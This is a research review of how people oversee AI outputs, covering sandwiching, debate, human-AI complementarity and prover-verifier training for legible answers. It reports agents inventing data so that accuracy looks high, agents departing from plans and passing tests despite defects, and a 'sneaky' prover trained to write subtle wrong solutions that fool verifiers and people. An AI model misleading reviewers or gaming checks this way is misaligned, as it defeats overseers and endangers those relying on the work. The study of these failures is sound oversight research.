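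After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence stayed about the same. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but showing reviewers which errors they missed seems worth testing.

People can also miss a basic error when the result looks finished. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so the agent usually invented this information from the same data it then used for prediction, which made the model's high accuracy meaningless. Of the 15 people who handed in a trained model, 11 left this error in. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's output closely,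 but they tended to finish less of the task.

### How experienced developers oversee agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of whom used software agents daily and had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers restricted what an agent could do, agreed a plan with it, divided the work into small pieces and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it while it worked.

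Many used shortcuts to save time in these reviews. They treated the plan as an accurate account of the work, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the code and summaries for anything odd. Some were more careful when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of code for larger systems, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

The shortcuts make sense when a full review would take longer than doing the work, but the other studies show that they can fail, because silent defects pass tests and an agent can depart from its plan. The interviews don't show how many errors the developers missed. They also date from July and August 2025, when agents were less capable, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at one company.

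Developers also tended to trust agents more in areas they didn't know. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had started learning only a month earlier. Experts may therefore check an agent's work less carefully where they most need help.

### Easier review for capable reviewers

The participants in these studies were mostly experienced with technology, and the Microsoft tasks required no specialist knowledge. Given time, participants could have found the aquarium prices themselves. In this respect they were more like the kidney specialist than the administrator. The final Microsoft study therefore suggests that a simpler record may save capable reviewers time without helping them catch more errors.

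That doesn't support the strong version of the claim. It is compatible with the no-harm version, but 12 people are too few to rule out a loss, and hit rates don't capture the harm of reviewers being more confident when they miss errors. The study also had no group of less expert reviewers, so it doesn't show whether the administrator would benefit more.

Other evaluations of these interfaces measure how easily people understand a record. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested how quickly and accurately eight people could find information about an agent's run. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 users of coding agents answered multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. They did better with a visual record than with the original log. But a question about where an error is reveals that there is one, which reviewers at work have to determine for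 themselves.

The list of assumptions may be the most useful part of the specification for both kinds of reviewer. If the agent assumed that a patient weighs 70 kg, the administrator could compare that with the patient's file, and a specialist who knows the patient might notice the mistake immediately. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest also marking any claimed result that no recorded action verified. If the agent reports checking the dose against the guideline, but the log shows that it never opened the guideline, the interface could point this out. Neither reviewer would need to read 59 actions to find the gap. A trial of these two features should leave out the ticks, or test them separately, because the ticks could make reviewers too confident to use the other features.

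## Scalable-oversight studies with non-expert judges

Most of the people who reviewed agents' records could have done the tasks themselves, whereas research on scalable oversight deals with AI systems that know more than the person checking them. Its best-known type of experiment, called sandwiching, involves both experts and non-experts. But the experts rarely use the tool being tested, so these experiments seldom show whether a tool built for non-experts also helps experts.

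### Experts as the answer key

In sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, researchers choose a task that an AI model does better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts use the oversight method under test to try to get reliable answers from the model, without help from experts. Experts then judge how well they did. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or opening a medical book. The non-experts represent future overseers of AI systems that outperform everyone, and the experts reveal mistakes that those overseers would have no way of discovering.

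Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. One group answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions, some at professional level. Another answered 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with only five minutes per question. Participants could question the model however they liked.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
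|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, but no experts took part. The researchers scored the answers against existing keys and took the last row from other publications.

The researchers also left out the two participants who most resembled experts. In each group of five, one person working alone beat the model's best result, with 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories. Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, so excluding these two made sense for the study. But the excluded results would have been the most relevant to a hospital that wants to know whether its specialists would benefit from the same chat interface.

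Later work uses experts in a similar way. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the expert only evaluates the finished document. For *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), experts confirmed that worked solutions were correct or marked the errors in them, so that other researchers could use the solutions to test oversight methods. In the hospital, the equivalent would be to have the kidney specialist list the correct doses and give only the administrator the new interface. The result would show how close the administrator came to the specialist's standard, but not whether the specialist would catch more or fewer errors with the interface.

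### Success without checking

Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants did well partly because they cross-examined the model. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that people who sent the model more than one message about an exam question were less likely to answer it correctly. The same was true when Bowman's team repeated the experiment, with participants sending an average of 3.6 messages before a right answer and 5.8 before a wrong one.

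Recchia and colleagues propose, more simply, that participants got good results by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the others. Someone who knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and uses a model that is right on 60% of the rest, will score 76% without detecting any errors by checking. This advantage over the model alone disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

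The reanalysis doesn't prove that participants used this strategy. Harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern. The number of messages also made no difference on the story questions.

In their first new experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose topics that few participants would know: surgery, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, first by guessing and then after questioning an AI model that was right about three of the four. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answers.

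Half of them also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it did help when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned to analyze those cases separately.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They all saw an AI answer, which was right 75% of the time, and half also received an AI-written list of points to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it.

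The list, a form of guidance, seems to have made participants slightly worse at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants with the list moved towards wrong answers as much as those without it, but moved towards right answers less. One reason may be that experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Doing research also made participants in both groups more confident in the AI's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants may have become surer of an answer whenever they confirmed any of the claims in it. Similarly, the hospital administrator could look up the drug, confirm that the kidneys remove it and that it comes in 10 mg tablets, and become more certain of a dose that is ten times too high.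 A bonus of $15 per correct answer did not prevent the effect.

Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the others, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. The group was small, so this is only weak evidence that seeing the AI's answer may hold back the most capable reviewers.

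The experiment can't test that idea properly. Some participants had professional experience in medicine or law, but the researchers checked only whether those participants did better overall, not whether the list affected them differently. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues add that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly".

### Combining human and AI answers

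If people and AI systems make different mistakes, a rule that chooses between their answers could do better than either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this with 1,886 questions about factual knowledge, long texts and signs of deception. More than 420 non-specialists and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered them. The best rules used the human answer only when the model's confidence was low and the human's was high enough.

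On the 952 questions reserved for the final test, the human majority was right 49.9% of the time, the AI 68.9% and the combination 69.3%. The gain over the AI alone was 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions. It was so small partly because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and partly because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong, so the rules couldn't identify those questions.

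Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the 122 questions where the AI's confidence was lowest. One showed people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI answered correctly and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. This help therefore mainly led people to adopt correct answers rather than detect wrong ones.

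The other kind of help split each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer those the AI was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by about 42 points on graduate-level science questions. Accuracy was zero on all three sets of questions about deception. For example, people who had to decide whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening were given questions about gardening. None of the smaller questions was about whether the system was deceiving anyone.

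A larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found more room for improvement. It used 3,957 questions related to AI safety, on which groups of three people were about as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (62.5% against 65.3%). The accuracy of a perfect rule for choosing between them would be:

share the AI gets right + share that only the people get right = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

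The rules that Shi and colleagues tested fell far short of this on average. Help from AI also made people worse at correcting its mistakes. On questions that Sonnet had got wrong, people were right 20.6% of the time when they saw three possible answers with reasons, compared with 36.7% without help. Splitting the questions into parts had a similar effect with Google's Gemini (21.8% against 36.2%). In both cases, the help made people more accurate on questions the AI had answered correctly, so their overall accuracy barely changed.

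People without help recognised 89.7% of a set of unsafe plans by AI agents. Those with help recognised fewer, 81.2% with one kind of help and 84.9% with the other, but they also accepted more of the safe plans. The researchers treat these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the drop.

The average here hides harm because the same people gain on questions where the AI needs no correction and lose on those where it does, not because novices gain and experts lose. The DeepMind fact-checking study found a similar loss when raters saw the AI's verdicts. Xu and colleagues point out that results could be very different with experts, whom neither team tested.

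### Non-programmers choosing database queries

Some studies compare experts with non-experts who use a tool. In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) asked people who couldn't program to choose between AI-written database queries, which are short programs that retrieve information. The tool ran each query on a tiny made-up database, and participants chose which result was right without seeing the queries.

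One request was for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query listed the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then kept the names on both lists. The error is easy to miss in the code. But in a database where Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, the query returns "Alice", and anyone can see that neither Alice has both pets.

The tool looks for databases on which the likeliest programs give different results, and keeps them small enough to read. It then updates the probability of each program by Bayes' rule:

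new probability ∝ old probability × chance of the person's choice if that program is right

Suppose the AI considers program A 60% likely and program B 40% likely, and people pick the right result 80% of the time. If someone picks B's result, the probability of B rises to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%. If someone picks B's result again on a second database, it rises to about 91%. The method therefore tolerates occasional mistakes, which matters because participants chose the right option only 72% of the time.

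Eleven university students with no experience with the query language used the tool on 240 requests. The table compares their results with the queries that database experts had written without the tool for the same requests several years earlier.

| Difficulty | Experts without the tool | Non-programmers with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 83% |
| Medium | 78% | 80% |
| Hard | 63% | 73% |
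| Extra hard | 50% | 47% |
| All | 75% | 75% |

The AI's first choice was right 59% of the time, so the students improved on it considerably. But this comparison doesn't show how the tool would affect experts' performance, because the experts in the table never used it.

Better evidence about experts comes from how the researchers made the answer key. Two of them went through all 240 requests with the tool and corrected 61 of the experts' queries. One query, for instance, looked for countries whose government was listed as "Republic" and missed those listed as "Federal Republic". The lead researcher behind the original dataset agreed with the corrections. So people who could program used an interface designed for people who couldn't, and found mistakes other experts made.

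This wasn't a controlled test, because the two researchers had built the tool and nobody checked how many of the 61 problems they would have found by rereading the code. Some corrections also reflect a change in standards, since the original experts had preferred short queries, such as one that returns a single name when several people tie for youngest. The answer key came from the tool, so it may favour the students who used the tool.

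### Splitting programs into parts

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 11 experts and 19 non-experts used the tool. Both groups repaired faulty AI-written programs for 30 competition problems. The experts could solve the hardest problems on a well-known programming site, and six had won medals in national or international competitions. The non-experts could solve medium problems but rarely hard ones.

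The tool rewrote each program as a set of smaller functions and described the purpose of each, but didn't correct the errors. In one case, it gave two special conditions their own functions, and programmers quickly noticed that a third was missing.

| | Programs fully repaired without the tool | Programs fully repaired with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Non-experts | 9 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

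Each group repaired ten more programs with the tool, and both gains were statistically significant. Experts also worked up to 2.4 times as fast and non-experts up to 3.3 times. Of these studies, this one comes closest to confirming the strong version of the claim. With only 30 problems, the difference between the two groups' gains has a standard error of roughly 16 percentage points, so the equal gains may be a coincidence.

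The experiment measured repair rather than error detection. Every program was faulty, so there were no false alarms to count. Wen and colleagues also didn't test the subtle errors that people tend to overlook. Their non-experts were competent programmers, much closer to the experts than the hospital administrator is to the kidney specialist. The researchers had also recruited both groups to supply the repairs and comments the tool learned from, so it wasn't designed specifically for the least expert.

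The tool still affected experts differently from much of the guidance in earlier studies. One plausible reason is that it reorganised the program without showing where the error was or whether there was one. Experts had less code to keep in mind at once and no verdict to defer to. The benefit came mainly on hard problems, which fits the idea that experts gain from help when the material strains their working memory.

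The experiment also found that people can't tell in advance which version of a program will help them. When asked to choose between two ways of splitting up a program, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. An AI model that had seen examples of earlier repairs was right 78.1% of the time. Designers may therefore learn very little by asking reviewers which interface looks more useful.

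### Debates judged by people without the text

In debate, another oversight method, two AI systems or people argue for opposite answers and a judge decides who is right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested this with questions about stories the judges couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. When AI systems argued instead, debate had no significant advantage. The better half of the judges were right in at least 90% of the human debates, but this doesn't show whether debate helped them more or less than the others.

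The "non-experts" in these experiments are people without access to the text. The same is true in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which took its figure for expert judges from earlier research instead of testing any. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave AI judges different personas or beliefs, which are not the same as different levels of expertise.

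Debate research could easily fill this gap because researchers can randomly assign access to a story, which they can't do with years of medical training. They could run the full two-by-two trial by giving half the judges the text and then showing a debate to half of each group. This would reveal whether debate helps or misleads someone who can look up the answer, although reading a story is only a rough substitute for professional knowledge.

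### If AI surpasses every specialist

Some researchers might regard the difference between experts and non-experts as temporary, because some AI outputs may eventually be too hard for anyone to judge unaided. Bowman and colleagues hope for methods that work even when AI systems outperform the best experts. If every overseer is a non-expert, designing tools for specialists is the same problem as designing them for non-experts.

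Suppose an AI system bases a dose on a simulation of thousands of interacting proteins. If no kidney specialist can follow the simulation, the specialist and the administrator are equally unable to check it, and the two may need the same help.

But the specialist can still check whether the simulation used the right kidney measurement, whether the predicted side effects are plausible, and whether the patient resembles those in the supporting studies. Many oversight methods split a hard task into parts for this reason. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that these methods assume a person can judge each part correctly, even though experts may disagree about some parts. Splitting still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but a specialist's knowledge would matter most for the parts that remain difficult.

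Expertise can also remain valuable when everyone has a good tool. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, experts repaired eight more programs than non-experts when neither group had the tool, and eight more when both did. But experts in *EduPanel* (2026) missed many errors despite their relevant knowledge. They assessed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts detected 55% of the ratings that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off.

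Even people who are less accurate than an AI system may know things that it doesn't. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet and Gemini shared more mistakes with each other than either did with people. A perfect rule for choosing between a model and a group of people would have been right 78–79% of the time, compared with 75% for choosing between the two models. The people were online raters, and specialists might add more.

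Recchia and colleagues expect such advantages to shrink as AI systems learn more. Textbook knowledge will probably lose its value to oversight first. Knowledge that nobody has written down may stay useful for longer. For example, a specialist may know that a patient has stopped taking another drug only because the patient mentioned it that morning.

The design of the interface affects whether the specialist uses that knowledge. If it opens with a persuasive case for the dose, the specialist may never think of the remark. If it first asks what the specialist knows about the patient that isn't in the file, the answer could expose an error that reasoning about the draft would never reveal. Shi and colleagues likewise suggest testing interfaces that ask for a human judgement before showing the AI's advice. The administrator, who has never met the patient, would have nothing to enter and would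 need help with the evidence instead.

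## Training AI to write answers a weaker checker can verify

Flags, checklists and debates leave the AI system's answer unchanged, but developers can also train the system to write answers that are easier to check. The goal is legibility, which is how easily a checker can tell from the writing whether an answer is correct. Plain wording helps, but a plainly worded solution can still skip the step that contains the mistake.

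In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a large language model to write solutions that a much smaller model could judge. The small model stood in for a human reviewer, so the researchers could design for a weak checker without asking people what they find difficult. They then tested whether the solutions were also easier for people to check.

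### The prover and the verifier

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had introduced the method for simpler tasks. A powerful but untrusted model, the prover, argues for an answer, and a weaker but trusted model, the verifier, decides whether to accept it. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the sign, and the verifier learned to check that location. If the image has no plus sign, a false claim fails this check whatever coordinates the prover sends.

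A good checking procedure needs to be both complete and sound. It is complete if the prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. It is sound if the verifier rejects every wrong solution, however the prover argues for it. A verifier that rejects everything is sound but not complete. Kirchner and colleagues aimed only for approximate versions of both.

The prover also has to produce convincing wrong solutions so that the verifier learns to reject them. Anil and colleagues found that verifiers trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive. Kirchner and colleagues therefore gave their prover a helpful role, in which it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" role, in which it should write wrong ones that the verifier accepts.

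Training adjusts the prover to earn more reward. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions. If s is the verifier's score for one solution minus the average score for the batch, the reward is:

- s, if s is above 0 and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
- −s, if s is above 0 and the solution does not suit the role
- −1, if s is 0 or below

A correct solution that scores 2 points above the average earns +2 in the helpful role and −2 in the sneaky role. One that scores below the average earns −1 in either role. The helpful prover therefore has to convince the verifier as well as be right.

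The researchers used school mathematics problems with known answers, so software could tell which solutions were correct. They trained the two models in rounds:

1. A fresh copy of the verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using half of the problems. Its examples come from the starting prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. A fresh copy of the prover practises both roles on the other half of the problems and earns the reward above.
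3. The new prover's solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled the verifier, join the verifier's examples for the next round.

A trick that worked in one round therefore tends to fail in the next. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the helpful solutions changed, using a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The starting model worked out the father's age in two short lines. After five rounds, the prover restated each fact from the problem just before using it.

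### Checking school mathematics in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They collected 15,983 judgements. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions, so nobody could raise their accuracy just by rejecting more solutions.

Training the model only to get correct answers made its solutions harder to check. They became longer, solved each problem in several ways and were eventually largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly than the starting model's solutions. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions.

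Over successive rounds of the prover-verifier game, contractors became faster and more accurate at checking solutions. By the end, they could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, and the prover solved many more problems than the starting model. The game therefore prevented a loss of legibility but did not make solutions easier to check than the starting model's.

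However, the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap the legibility tax, after *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post that describes performance lost through alignment as one kind of "alignment tax". The comparison may overstate the tax, because the researchers could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but its solutions were still readable.

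The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds, and people found them harder to spot. This result comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have caught fewer errors partly because of fatigue. If the result holds, training for legibility also produces a model that is good at misleading reviewers. A hospital could use such a model to plant realistic errors when testing an interface, but would have to keep it away from real drafts.

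### Weak, but not the weakest

Kirchner and colleagues also varied the size of the verifier, measured by how much computing power its initial training had used.

| Verifier's computing power, relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Unstable training, inaccurate prover, poor legibility |
| About one thousandth to one sixtieth | Stable training, increasingly accurate helpful prover |
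| Equal | Accurate prover, poor legibility, verifier no harder to fool in later rounds |

With the smallest verifier, the prover answered a question about the age of Shawna's father by writing a long string of empty introductions and giving a total of 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that such a weak verifier may be unable to check solutions. When the verifier is the same size as the prover, they suspect that the sneaky prover can more easily predict and exploit the verifier's mistakes.

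Within the range of verifier sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. Provers trained only to attack a verifier could still fool one with a thousandth of their computing power until the fourth round, but none fooled one with a hundredth after the first round.

For oversight, this suggests training AI to write for a weak checker, but not the weakest possible one. If a reader can't tell a safe dose from a dangerous one, training the AI to convince that reader will reward whatever sounds reassuring. A newly qualified pharmacist might be a better target than a hospital administrator, because the pharmacist needs the steps spelled out but can recognise a wrong one.

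There is little evidence for this advice. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that poor settings caused the failures at both extremes of verifier size. They tuned one of the main settings, the mix of examples from earlier rounds, only for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power, then used that mix for the others. The main human test also covered only that verifier. The only human data on the equal-sized verifier come from the flawed pilot. For the other sizes, "worked" describes the training, not how well people could check the results.

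### Hurried people and small models

Most adults can solve school mathematics problems given enough time, so the contractors' main obstacle was probably the 45-second limit, not a lack of knowledge. That makes them more like a kidney specialist at the end of a long shift than like the administrator. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that training AI to write for a weak checker helps capable people in a hurry, compared with training it for correctness alone. It doesn't show whether they would still benefit if they had more time.

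Kirchner and colleagues did not sort the contractors by expertise. They also excluded four whose judgements were no better than chance, which may have removed the people who found checking hardest. Researchers could still use the existing data to test whether better checkers gained as much as weaker ones, because each contractor made more than 200 judgements on average. They could measure skill with half of each person's judgements and the gain with the other half. This would avoid the problem in the mammography reanalysis, where luck may have partly determined who counted as a top reader.

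Unlike a human novice, a small model doesn't get tired or lose its place in a long text, but it may lack facts that any adult knows. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, studied what makes text useful to small models, using 84,000 chains of reasoning from 12 larger models. They gave a small model the beginning of a chain and tested whether it could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, though the correlation was modest (−0.39). The most accurate model ranked 11th of the 12 for usefulness, but one of the next most accurate ranked first.

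Roytburg and colleagues then asked small models to judge whether chains of reasoning were correct. In competition mathematics, the models whose reasoning was more useful were also easier to check. In graduate-level science, this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the length of the reasoning. They suggest that a small model can check a calculation from what is written but can't check a scientific fact it doesn't know. Similarly, a small verifier could confirm that two 5 mg tablets make 10 mg, but not that 10 mg is safe for a particular patient. Training a hospital's AI system to satisfy this verifier might therefore make the arithmetic in a draft clearer without making the medical claims easier to check.

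The texts that work best for models may also differ from those that work best for people. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ranked third of 12 for usefulness to small models. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), R1's reasoning was the most useful for training other models, but people rated it the hardest to understand and the most mentally demanding. These ratings did not test whether people could detect errors, but they are a reason to test legibility on people before relying on a model to judge it.

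Nobody seems to have tested prover-verifier training with human checkers on material harder than school mathematics, which is now far below what AI systems can do. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes a trial with ten unpublished research-level problems. For seven of them, at least one AI system produced a solution that expert referees judged correct or in need of only minor revisions. Checking such solutions requires specialist knowledge that the contractors did not need for school mathematics.

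### Smaller steps and expert readers

A text for weak checkers usually has more and smaller steps, which may not suit experts. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, provide a way to think about this trade-off. In their mathematical model, a person checks an AI system's answer one detail at a time and rejects it as soon as a check fails. If the system supplies every detail adequately and there is enough time for all n checks, the chance that the person accepts a correct answer is at least:

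c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

Each c is the chance that the person carries out that check correctly, which depends on effort, mental load and expertise. Adding checks makes the person less likely to accept a wrong answer but more likely to reject a right one.

Suppose a correct dosing calculation comes in two versions, one with 5 large steps and one with 15 small ones. The rates in the table are invented.

| | 5 large steps | 15 small steps |
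|---|---|---|
| Specialist: chance of checking each step correctly | 98% | 99% |
| Specialist: chance of accepting the calculation | 90% | 86% |
| Administrator: chance of checking each step correctly | 80% | 97% |
| Administrator: chance of accepting the calculation | 33% | 63% |

The small steps almost double the administrator's chance of accepting the correct calculation but slightly lower the specialist's, because each step is only a little easier for someone who already understands it. This is like the expertise reversal effect. The overall effect on experts could still be positive if smaller steps also helped them catch errors in wrong calculations. Zhang and colleagues tested no human participants, so the size of these effects in practice is unknown.

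Tao has a different concern about experts, which is that AI-written proofs can be "too slickly written" and present routine and difficult steps as equally easy. In proofs by people, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful passage often shows where the author struggled, and an experienced reader slows down there. Training that makes every step look easy to a weak verifier could remove such signals. Tao's argument is mainly about learning from proofs, but a specialist checking a draft might also miss a doubtful assumption that reads as smoothly as the rest. A draft could restore the signal by stating which steps depend on judgement or uncertain evidence.

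### Solving first, rewriting afterwards

One way to avoid the legibility tax is to have one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this split, partly because training a model's own reasoning to look good might teach it to hide its intentions.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained a solver only for correct answers and then left it unchanged. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work for a smaller verifier to check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer when playing a faithful role and argue for a wrong answer when playing a sneaky one.

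| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The last row probably exaggerates the advantage. Kim and Lee repeated the ordinary game with other models and several changes to the method, and found a much larger tax than the original, which they put at about 60% accuracy against 80%. They add that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may be another main cause of the tax.

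Kim and Lee did not test the rewritten solutions on people, so their results show that separating the tasks preserves accuracy but not that it produces legible text. One of their examples is a reason for caution. The problem is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's solution calculated 126 books for today and then gave the answer as 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution contained almost the same steps and gave 126 as the answer. Training had shortened the faithful solution but removed the one step that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one. A preliminary attempt with a verifier a third of the size produced only limited improvements in legibility, which fits the advice against using the weakest checker.

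There is evidence from human checkers that changing a solution's format can also help. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 125 people to check school mathematics solutions in one of four formats. All four presented the same reasoning, and the researchers made the interactive versions by prompting an AI model, with no extra training.

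| Format | Errors detected | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step text | 73.5% | 64.7 s |
| Text with coloured highlights, one step at a time | 80.6% | 60 s |
| Code-like steps | 82.5% | 60 s |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 57.9 s |

The pool contained 450 wrong solutions and only 50 correct ones, so these detection rates are weak evidence about false alarms. The interactive formats also showed a summary of the problem beside the solution, which may explain some of the benefit. Still, the experiment suggests that developers can make reasoning easier to check without making the model less accurate.

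Separating solving from rewriting could also help a hospital with both expert and non-expert reviewers. Two translators, each trained against a verifier of suitable strength, could turn the same solution into a detailed version for the administrator and a shorter one for the specialist. Both versions would need to give the same dose and link to the solver's original work, so that reviewers could look for steps the translator had dropped. A two-by-two trial, in which both groups check both versions, would show whether specialists check the shorter one better or whether the hospital could give everyone the detailed one.
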